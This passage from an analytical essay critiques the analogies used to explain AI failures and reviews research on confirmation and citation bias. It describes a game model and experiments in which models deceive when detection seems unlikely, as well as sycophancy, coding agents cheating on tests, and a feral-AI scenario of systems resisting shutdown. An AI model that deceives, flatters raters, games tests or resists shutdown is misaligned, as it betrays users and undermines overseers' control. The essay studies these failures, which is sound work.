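|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Flatters | Flatters |
| 30% | 80% | Is honest | Is honest |
| 60% | 90% | Can settle into either habit | Is honest |
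| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Is honest |

In the third row, a system that always flatters keeps flattering. It wins approval 60 percent of the time, infers that honesty would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and never finds out that the true figure is 90 percent. With these numbers, it would switch to honesty if it gave an honest answer more than a fifth of the time. In the last row, whichever answer the system has been giving does badly, so the other one looks better. Xu and colleagues conclude that raters must approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time, not just reward honesty more than flattery.

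The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that these failures are "structural necessities". Flattery is the only possible habit when raters approve of it more than half the time and of honesty less than half the time. A system with perfect knowledge would also flatter in that case, so the wrong model doesn't explain the flattery. The wrong model makes a difference only when raters usually approve of both flattery and honesty or usually reject both.

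Even those cases depend on how developers collect the ratings. If raters see a flattering and an honest answer side by side and pick one, the two approval rates add up to 100 percent. The supposedly wrong model assumes this, so the trap disappears.

The paper's result on hallucination is its theorem on flattery with different labels. Confident falsehood replaces flattery, truth replaces honesty, and the proof is unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a conceptual generalisation and not a new theorem. But the two failures have the same mathematics because the researchers assumed the same kind of wrong model for both. The theory doesn't connect how often raters approve of flattery with how often they approve of confident errors. Learning one rate therefore doesn't help to predict the other, which means that the theory as it stands supplies no mutual information in Myrvold's sense.

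The model of strategic deception is different. The system can be honest for a certain reward of 10, or deceive, which brings 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deception pays only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. The true chance is higher, but the system can believe only values within a certain range. If that whole range is below 45 percent, the system always deceives, no matter how often it is caught, and if the whole range is above 45 percent, it is always honest. Both results follow almost immediately from the range of values the system can believe.

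The remaining case is a range that includes values on both sides of 45 percent. Honesty is then stable, but deception remains rationalizable, and Xu and colleagues treat this as a way for deception to persist. The theorem they take from Esponda and Pouzo doesn't support this, because it shows only that behaviour must be rationalizable to last. In this case, every deception provides evidence about the risk, and a learner that kept the evidence would eventually find the risk too high and stop deceiving.

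Six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, played versions of these games in the paper's experiments, which involved no training. Each made 50 choices in a row and saw the results of the last ten. In the sycophancy game, behaviour broadly matched the table. Models were almost always honest when honesty did well and flattery badly, varied widely from run to run when both did well, and switched most often when both did badly.

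But a learner with the right kind of model could produce the same pattern. Suppose it estimates the two approval rates separately, assumes 50 percent for any answer it hasn't tried lately, and always picks the answer with the higher estimate. If flattery wins approval 60 percent of the time, the learner keeps flattering. If flattery wins approval only 20 percent of the time, it switches to honesty, and if honesty does badly too, it may soon switch back. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a wrong model of the world from a short memory and too little exploration. A better test would show a system ten honest answers, nine of which failed to win approval, and have it estimate how often flattery would succeed. A system with Xu and colleagues' wrong model should estimate 90 percent, and one that estimates the rates separately should answer about 50 percent.

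In the deception game, the researchers set the models' beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Models told to be overconfident chose deception nearly every time, even as the chance of being caught approached certainty. Models told to be pessimistic almost never did, even when there was no risk. This shows that an instruction can outweigh a run of contrary results. But because the researchers supplied the rigid beliefs, the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

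The explanation applies to real models only if a model has something that works as an estimate of approval, and its estimates for agreement and for honesty move in opposite directions. Training would also have to push the model towards whichever answer the estimate favoured. Common methods of reinforcement learning don't obviously work that way. They sample several answers, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely, so a model that sometimes gives a better-scoring honest answer can become more honest without estimating what its raters will approve of. The experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues also count somewhat against the explanation's assumptions, because they could increase a model's agreement with false claims while barely changing its agreement with true ones. But that finding concerns behaviour, and a model might separate the two kinds of agreement in its answers without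 separating them in its estimates of approval.

### AI training and natural selection

Natural selection has influenced arguments about AI risk more than any other borrowed mechanism. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of the argument from its defenders. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed, so squirrels now hide nuts because they have an urge to, not as part of a plan to pass on their genes. An urge was easier for selection to produce, because a plan would require concepts such as winter and mating, and squirrels had to survive long before any brain could hold those concepts.

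Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sweetness was a good sign of nutrition for our ancestors. Once people could manufacture sweets, the tastiest food was often bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its score, is like evolution in that it produces whatever works and is easiest to reach. They think this is probably part of why chatbots flatter and hallucinate. They expect a superintelligence to end up with many such drives, which would no longer produce what its makers wanted once it had enough power and new options.

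Natural selection and gradient descent share some mathematics. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. Selection then moves a population's traits in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent moves a network's parameters in the direction that reduces error fastest. As with the fish and the wages, the equation does not specify what is changing.

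The main objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution changes genomes. A genome builds a brain with some basic rewards, and the brain then learns for decades from its surroundings. Gradient descent changes the AI network itself. Pope therefore thinks that evolution resembles a developer's choice of architecture and training settings, and that AI training resembles one person's learning over a lifetime. On this view, a modern human who loves ice cream is a new system trained on new data, rather than an ancestral system trained in one environment and released into another.

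*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this is hardly reassuring. If the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on its data and training conditions, then developers who keep changing both should expect to keep getting different goals.

Critics add that a genome is a very poor tool for specifying an abstract goal, because it would have to make every brain, in any environment, care about something no human understood until the nineteenth century. Developers have much finer control over a network. It is also unclear whether evolution failed by its own standard, since humans reproduce far better than chance, though far less well than possible. Most people want children, and the drives that distract humans from reproduction also helped them build societies that support billions.

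The defenders' best reply is a thought experiment in the *Response*. If humans had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness above all else, and civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely take that as good news about AI. What actually happened must then be at least slightly bad news.

The fact that humans ended up with goals other than fitness is evidence that training processes generally produce unintended goals, but its strength depends on how likely that outcome was if they generally don't. Suppose you think the outcome was 90 percent likely if training generally produces unintended goals, and 80 percent likely even if it doesn't, because genomes specify goals so badly. The Bayes factor is then 1.125, and your confidence that training generally produces unintended goals rises from 50 percent to 53. Someone who replaces the 80 percent with a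 much lower number should become much more confident, and the dispute is mostly about what that number should be.

One step in the squirrel argument may also not hold for language models. Squirrels evolved an urge rather than a goal because the urge came before any brain could represent the goal. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing before they train it to be helpful, so it already has some concept of helpfulness that the later training can use. In Bartha's terms, this difference affects the causal link itself.

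Yudkowsky and Soares have two answers. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, points out that a system can understand friendliness without becoming friendly. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that the training data are ambiguous. If raters reward an answer whenever they think it helped them, the data fit "help people" and "make people say you helped" equally well. This second answer is strong, but it depends little on evolution, since it applies to any training process that scores outward behaviour. A researcher can test it by finding cases where the two goals lead to different answers.

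Some differences between evolution and gradient descent matter much less. Evolution has no intentions, but neither does gradient descent, so this doesn't affect the argument. Nor does it matter that one works on DNA and the other on numbers in a computer. Oversight is a more important difference, because developers can test a model, notice a bad habit and retrain the model, and nobody did that for our ancestors. But this helps only with habits the developers can detect.

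### The sharp left turn

Pope's title refers to the "sharp left turn", another conclusion that people draw from evolution. In this scenario, an AI system's abilities suddenly increase across many fields at once, and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters point out that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, while the human genome barely changed.

Pope attributes the explosion to culture. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If a human brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, Pope estimates, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't throw away what a network has learned after each small adjustment to its design, so they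 have no similar waste to eliminate. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which means other carmakers can learn little from its safety record.

Pope follows the form of reasoning that Norton recommends by identifying the fact responsible for the outcome in the source and arguing that it is absent from the target. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would exclude most historical comparisons. That objection is weak if Pope's explanation is complete, because a complete explanation removes the reason to expect the same outcome in the target, but it is stronger if the explanation is uncertain. Many animals pass on skills by imitation, so learning between generations existed long before humans, and it is unclear why only humans gained so much from it. The decisive event might have been language,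 cooking or the start of culture.

The *Response* also points out that AI systems could soon do AI research or collect their own training data, much as people use culture to teach their children. Pope agrees that both could make progress very fast, but expects a less abrupt change and more chances to experiment along the way. The disagreement is now mainly about AI research, and evolutionary history does little to resolve it.

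### Wild and domesticated machines

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will literally act on AI systems, because AI development meets the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for it: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, he expects competition between companies to produce AI systems that are selfish and seek power.

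In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, which has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Wild animals are selfish because they evolved under blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, based on Lewontin's conditions, to show that AI systems undergo it, and then relies on a narrow definition, which requires blind selection, to predict how they will turn out. In Hesse's terms, there is a positive analogy between AI development and evolution in the wild, but it doesn't include the blind selection that makes animals selfish.

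The argument draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that something can be more or less Darwinian. AI development differs from the clearest biological cases because companies copy ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and engineers redesign whole systems instead of waiting for small mutations. The difference that matters most to the argument is that people choose which systems to build and release.

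Competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its inner workings are opaque, but they note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity.

The reply works for traits that breeders can see. A dog can't hide its temperament to get through a breeding programme, but a capable AI system might hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have a reason to hide selfishness only if it were already selfish, so selection can't be the original source. That seems right as a criticism of Hendrycks, but it doesn't exclude other sources, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to survive and gain resources. Their paper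 sets this idea aside. Boudry returns to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which says the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can also be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for deadliness. Even well-meaning people select for whatever they like. Raters who like agreement end up with AI systems that agree with them, just as breeders who liked floppy ears ended up with floppy-eared animals. Domestication is therefore a better model for sycophancy than wild selection is, but it gives no similar reason to expect scheming, which the selectors don't want.

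Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. Given enough variation and generations, selection would then favour systems that resist being switched off. Whether this happens depends on who controls copying, and people can monitor that directly.

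### Whether direct evidence replaces the analogy

Some critics want to drop analogies from the debate altogether, complaining that people choose a comparison for the impression it gives. Someone who compares raising an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and dangerous when grown, could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. Either animal can illustrate a possibility, but to estimate how likely that possibility is, a researcher would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that don't support her view.

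Defenders can fairly reply that nobody has a detailed theory of future AI systems to use instead. Someone who extends current trends also chooses a set of cases, recent AI models, and assumes that the next ones will resemble them. But recent models, unlike squirrels and chimpanzees, are at least built and trained like the systems in question.

For the failures of current models, direct evidence now outweighs the comparison with evolution. Sycophancy and reward hacking already show that training on an imperfect measure can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Experiments have also found things the comparison could not have predicted, such as the separate directions for praise and for agreement with false claims. Some results fit the comparison badly. A squirrel's urge to hoard doesn't respond to instructions, but in Ozer and Nti's exploratory run, a sentence putting the specification above the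 tests stopped coding agents from cheating. Those tasks were small, and other habits may be harder to change, but that has to be settled by experiments on models rather than by the comparison.

The comparison is still somewhat relevant to systems far more capable than today's. The *Response* argues that success with current models is weak evidence about later ones, because the worry was always that safety methods would fail as abilities grew. In human history, a large increase in ability separated people's drives from the results that had originally favoured those drives. But this is only one example, and its learning process differs from AI training in ways that affect the conclusion. It is a reason to look for the same separation in AI systems, but a poor basis for estimating how likely it is.

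Pope suggests taking a safety method that researchers developed for one kind of model, adding an unrelated advance in capability, and measuring whether the method works less well. Pope expects some interference, but no more than ordinary engineering can fix. Since the disagreement is about large increases in capability, researchers would learn the most by repeating the test with larger and larger advances. If the method lost more of its effect with each one, the defenders' worry would be supported by evidence from AI itself.

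## Experiments on how people judge explanations

Until someone runs that test, people have to judge how much the comparison with evolution explains. For more than sixty years, psychologists have studied how well people make such judgements. Their best-known finding is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

### Testing a rule only where it should hold

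In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, each student proposed other sets of three numbers, gave a reason for each set, and learned whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18, learned that each set fitted, and announced the guess. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right at the first attempt.

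Those six tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the students who got it wrong tried fewer than four. They were also much more willing to try sets that conflicted with their own ideas. For each set that agreed with the reasons they had given, they tried about 1.8 that didn't, compared with 0.24 for the other students.

Hearing that a rule was wrong helped some students, but in more than half of cases the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One first said that the middle number is the mean of the outer two, and then that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. Both rules describe evenly spaced numbers. Wason compared this to someone blaming a failed spell on their pronunciation. A researcher can make the same mistake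 by renaming a mechanism after its prediction fails.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students' approach is usually more sensible than it looks. They called checking cases where you expect to find what you are looking for the positive test strategy. Many later experiments found that people rely on it, but whether it misleads them depends on how the rule they have in mind differs from the correct one.

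Suppose a researcher thinks that coding agents cheat when a test contradicts the specification. The table shows which experiments could prove her wrong, depending on what really makes the agents cheat.

| What really makes agents cheat | Tasks with a contradiction | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any tests they can see (her rule is too narrow) | Always agree with her | Can prove her wrong |
| A contradiction, but only if nobody says whether the specification or the test takes priority (her rule is too broad) | Can prove her wrong | Always agree with her |
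| A tight deadline, with or without a contradiction (her rule is partly right by chance) | Can prove her wrong | Can prove her wrong |

As in the first row, the rule Wason's students proposed was too narrow. Every set that fitted it also fitted the real rule, so no positive test could have revealed the mistake.

The researcher doesn't know which row she is in, but she may know roughly how common cheating is. If agents cheat on a fraction p of all tasks, and her rule picks out about the same fraction, then

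- (chance that a positive test proves her wrong) / (chance that a negative test does) = (1 − p) / p

Suppose agents cheat on 10 of 100 tasks, and a researcher's rule for predicting cheating picks out 10 tasks, five of which are the same. If she checks a task where she expects cheating (a positive test), she has a 50 percent chance of finding that she is wrong. If she checks one of the other 90, the chance is under 6 percent. Positive tests are therefore the better choice for anything rare, as long as the rule picks out about as many cases as there are.

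Claims that AI safety failures share one mechanism are often much too broad, and their supporters often start from known failures and check whether the mechanism was present in each. Wang and colleagues do this in their list of ways to exploit a proxy gap. Klayman and Ha's analysis shows that checking known failures can reveal that a mechanism isn't necessary for failure, but not that it is often present without failure. If the mechanism is broad enough to appear in almost every failure, the check will almost always succeed. A better test of a broad claim is to look for models that have the supposed cause and behave well. For the forest analogy, these would be heavily corrected models that never fail badly.

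A small change to Wason's task suggests another way to notice such cases. Klayman and Ha describe a version in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying whether it fit the rule. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else, so the problem was the same. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated the two labels as separate rules and ran positive tests on both. Someone studying AI failures could likewise write down a rule for when models behave well and test that too.

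### Judging studies by their results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested scientists who probably cared about the answer, whereas Wason's students had no reason to care what the rule was. He sent a made-up study to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal, and 67 returned reviews. The study asked whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest when the rewards stop, which most behaviourists denied. All the referees read the same introduction and methods, but some saw results that supported the behaviourist view and others saw the same results with the labels swapped.

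Referees who saw welcome results rated the methods 4.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who saw unwelcome results rated the same methods 2.4. The difference is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but one group had only 12 referees and the other 14, so the true difference could be close to zero or twice as large. Their recommendations on whether to publish differed in the same direction, at 3.2 and 1.8. Referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw welcome ones, which suggests that the bias was mainly against unwelcome results.

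Because of a typing error, the paper also described dividing eight children evenly into threes, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees who read unwelcome results noticed a problem, compared with three of the 12 who read welcome ones. Every complaint was correct, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the bias. Suppose referees like these review 100 flawed papers that support their view and 100 that oppose it, and reject every paper in which they notice the flaw. They would accept about 75 of the supporting papers but only 29 of the opposing ones. Anyone who then counted the published papers would think the evidence favoured the referees' view by more than two to one.

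Jonathan Koehler found a similar bias on both sides of a dispute in 1993. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38 and 30 percent replied. They rated versions of an invented telepathy study that differed in quality and in whether the result was positive. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result agreed with their views. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. Because the reply rates were low, those who answered may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

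Some of this is reasonable, because a surprising result can be a sign that something went wrong. Suppose a sound study gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and a flawed one 50 percent of the time, and that half of all studies are sound. A sceptic who gives telepathy a 5 percent chance and reads a study that found it should lower the chance that the study is sound from 50 percent to 22 percent. A believer who gives telepathy a 95 percent chance should raise it to 63 percent. Both are reasoning correctly, even though they began with the same estimate of the study's soundness and now disagree.

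But this reasoning applies only to flaws the reader can't see, so it doesn't explain why Mahoney's referees overlooked an error printed on the page. It also means that a sceptic's low opinion of a telepathy study comes partly from her doubts about telepathy, so she can't use the study's poor quality as a further reason for those doubts.

Later experiments mostly agree with these findings. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading it, and those who predicted correctly rated the study's methods more highly. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology read an abstract that presented the same findings as either neuroscience or parapsychology. They rated the neuroscience version as more valid and reliable, and readers who believed more strongly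 in the paranormal gave the parapsychology version higher ratings.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a larger trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The reviewers found more errors in a paper that reported no difference between treatments than in an otherwise identical paper that reported a benefit. This preference for positive findings isn't quite the same as a preference for findings one agrees with, but both would help a framing whose supporters review each other's work. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. According to Discover, the few earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects than a later one with a plan fixed in advance.

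### Explaining away the exceptions

Even people with no prior opinion can acquire a bias by trying to explain what they see. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could learn the answers by memorising the colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with one type suited to cold places and the other to hot ones. This pattern always held for half of the participants, but failed for two of the ten vehicles for the other half. After each answer, some participants had to explain why the vehicle might belong to its category, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking.

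When the pattern had exceptions, the people who explained took 0.38 standard deviations longer to learn. About 52 percent of them never classified all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, using age and personality as only partly reliable guides. Those who explained made more mistakes, by 0.54 standard deviations, than people who expected to explain later. Most of the extra mistakes were on the exceptions, and they continued through all five rounds even though participants saw the right answer every time.

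When the patterns had no exceptions, explaining did no measurable harm, and in the first experiment it helped people learn the pattern. Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can be useful when the data are noisy, because an odd case might otherwise lead people away from a real pattern.

Another study suggests that people who explain want more than accurate predictions. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people eight imaginary creatures, some of which ate flies and some crabs. An obvious rule, based on where the creatures lived, worked for six. For some participants, the other two were newborns, so "land animals eat flies and water animals eat crabs, except newborns" gave the right answer every time. A less obvious rule, based on the direction of the snout, covered all eight without exceptions. People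 who had to explain were more likely to find the snout rule, apparently even when the rule about newborns already worked perfectly. The evidence is fairly weak. In the first experiment, the effect wasn't significant when Kon and Lombrozo separately analysed the people who saw the newborns, and in the second it was only just significant.

The search for a single rule succeeded because the experimenters had included one, but AI failures may not share one. A researcher who has good separate explanations of flattery and test-gaming may still feel that something is missing, but that feeling isn't evidence of a common cause. Looking for one may still be worth a few months, provided she keeps a list of the failures that don't fit. If her proposed cause is flawed rewards, the list would include goal misgeneralisation that occurs even when the reward is specified correctly.

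Peters and colleagues argue, based on findings from across the cognitive sciences, that scientists overgeneralise by default. These findings give us reason to expect that AI researchers do too, but they don't test this directly.

### The appeal of a more basic science

A borrowed framing also brings the vocabulary of another science, which may make an explanation more satisfying without making it better. Deena Weisberg and colleagues first reported such an effect in 2008. As *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes, they asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others circular, and some contained neuroscience that added nothing, mainly because it restated part of the finding in terms of the brain. People without advanced training preferred the explanations with neuroscience.

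Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer, which might have accounted for their higher ratings. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently raised the ratings. In a second study, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They usually chose the good one, but *Idea Technology and Ideology* notes that they did not when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

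In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor then tested whether the effect was specific to neuroscience. They found the same preference in several sciences when an explanation mentioned smaller parts or more fundamental processes, such as irrelevant chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding.

Several independent laboratories replicated the original neuroscience effect, but recent results are less favourable. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find the broader effect in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*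 (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without neuroscience. A related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, has replicated less well. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it.

So we can't assume that people accept AI framings because mathematics or biology impresses them. The effect would also apply only to framings from fields that seem more fundamental than the study of chatbots, as statistics might but criminology and forestry don't. And these experiments concern irrelevant material, while a borrowed theory can be highly relevant. For example, Wang and Huang's economic theory implies that more effort on one quality leaves less for another, which doesn't follow from a plain statement that raters reward flattery.

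A reader can check for irrelevant material by removing the borrowed terms and seeing whether the explanation loses any predictions. "Flattery won the struggle for survival among possible answers" and "training made flattering answers more common because raters liked them" predict the same thing. The first may still be a useful illustration, but the reference to evolution gives no extra reason to believe the explanation.

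### Whether biased advocates can help

None of these experiments measured how AI researchers assess a framing. Most participants were students or online volunteers who spent about an hour or less on an unfamiliar task. Mahoney's and Koehler's participants were specialists, but each judged a single invented study. AI researchers have more knowledge, more time and colleagues who criticise them, which could make them less biased, but their reputations also depend on particular ideas, which could make them more biased.

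An experimenter could test whether a borrowed framing helps AI researchers predict how models behave. The experimenter would give all the researchers the same results on several models, present those results to half of them through the framing, and ask everyone to predict how another model will behave. The framing would be useful if it made predictions more accurate, but if it only made researchers more confident, they would have reason to distrust its appeal.

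Even if individual researchers are biased, their field might not be. Many scientists think commitment to an idea is necessary. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* describes interviews that Ian Mitroff published in 1974 with scientists involved in the Apollo moon landings. In the first round, every one of them thought it naïve to picture scientists as emotionally disinterested. One said that each idea needs "a personal representative" to keep it from being abandoned too early. For example, Ozer and Nti's first predictions from criminology failed, and researchers with no attachment to the approach might have stopped before the run that eliminated cheating.

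The sociologist Robert Merton described organised scepticism as something a scientific community needs, meaning that scientists accept a claim only after it has survived scrutiny by their peers. This can work even if the peers are biased too, as long as they are biased in different directions.

By Mahoney's figures, a referee has a 25 percent chance of noticing a paper's flaw if they like the result and a 71 percent chance if they don't. If two referees from the same camp review each flawed paper independently, at least one of them notices the flaw in 44 percent of the papers they like and 92 percent of those they dislike. With one referee from each camp, the figure is 78 percent whichever side the paper supports. Each referee is still biased, but the bias no longer favours either side. If the two camps share an assumption, however, neither will look for mistakes in it.

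Critics also need access to the evidence. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation called N-rays, and other physicists at first confirmed it. The claim collapsed after a sceptic went to watch the experiment and concluded that the observers were mistaken. Criticism can also be slow. Nautilus' *The trouble with scientists* describes how physicists quickly refuted a 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, but warns that science doesn't always correct itself so smoothly. If authors mostly cite work that supports them, readers may never learn of a refutation.

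Finally, somebody has to be willing to change their mind. One of Mitroff's scientists said that a good scientist defends a theory but gives it up when most of the evidence is against it. If a theory's advocates won't give it up, undecided researchers have to reject it, which they can do only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. In AI safety, people from many fields already promote rival framings, but they need more specific predictions, such as Wang and Huang's about giving a model more tools. An economist who expects that prediction to hold and a psychologist who doesn't could both run the experiment, and their opposing biases would give each a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. Some opponents go further and design the study together.

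## Studies of how research literatures are summarised

Opponents can find mistakes in each other's experiments, but most people never read the experiments and rely on summaries instead. Someone proposing a unifying explanation usually writes such a summary, collecting studies of flattery, test-gaming and deception and arguing that a single mechanism explains them. The summary can mislead readers even if every study in it is sound.

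Suppose laboratories have run 40 sound tests of the forest analogy. Heavily corrected models failed worse than lightly corrected ones in 20 tests and less badly in the other 20, so the tests give the analogy no overall support. A researcher who searches for phrases like "safety training backfires" finds 16 tests that support the analogy and only four that don't. Because she never decided what counts as a large failure, she can drop two of the four as too minor, which leaves 16 out of 18 in favour. The next author cites five of the 16 and none of the exceptions. Someone else then cites that author for the "finding" that overcorrected models fail badly, though everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

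### A belief about muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced how papers on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, cited one belief. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched a medical database for every English-language paper on the subject up to October 2007. He found 242 papers that discussed the protein or its precursors in this disease, with 675 citations bearing on the belief, and labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

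Four papers with original data supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory and did not properly count the affected fibres. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. The laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

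Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94 percent went to the four supportive papers. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the gap, because the laboratory behind the supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones. One of those two never received a citation from the laboratory's members, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

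Reviews spread the belief further. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains that lead from one paper to another through the works they cite. Ninety-five percent of these paths ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Those figures exaggerate the imbalance because a single review can create many paths. If 20 papers cite a review that cites ten others, the review creates 200 two-step paths. The citation counts, 636 supportive and 21 critical, are a fairer measure.

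Later papers also restated guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given for this claim, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing. In another case, three papers cited a laboratory's results as confirmation, although the laboratory had found none of the protein in three of five patients, and its precursor in only a few fibres of the other two.

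Greenberg studied what researchers believed, not whether they were right, so his results don't show that the protein is harmless to muscle. When he simulated a literature in which every supportive statement came with equivalent critical citations, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is less impressive than it sounds, because authority is scored by citations, and adding citations to a paper is bound to raise its score. He also chose only one belief to study. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where the citation network contained only two citations to an article questioning the operation.

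### How common citation bias is

Citation bias is the tendency to cite studies because of their results. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 studies of this bias from many fields. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them. Articles that claimed support for the hypothesis they tested received 2.7 times as many as other articles. The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

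The average bias is far smaller than the one Greenberg found, but it is enough to mislead. If half of the articles on a framing support it and half oppose it, and the supporting articles are cited 2.7 times as often, then 73 percent of citations are to supporting articles.

The measured size of citation bias depends on what researchers adjust for. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) reports that Jannot and colleagues found authors cited significant results twice as often as non-significant ones, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for journal prestige. Gøtzsche objects that prestigious journals may prefer significant results. If so, prestige is part of how the bias works, and adjusting for it hides the bias. He also describes reviews of pneumococcal vaccines that cited unsupportive trials about twice as readily as supportive ones. Most of the later trials were unsupportive, so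 the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work.

Citation bias can be unintentional. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls citing three twin studies in talks, all of which found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a 2005 study with very different results, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature to write a review.

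The bias adds to others. *Can you trust the published literature?* describes a set of antidepressant trials in which ten negative results were published as positive. Selective publication, favourable wording and selective citation distorted the evidence further.

### One set of data, many analysts

A reviewer who cites every study still depends on how each study's researchers chose to analyse their data. Many-analysts studies measure how much those choices matter by giving the same data and question to several people who work independently.

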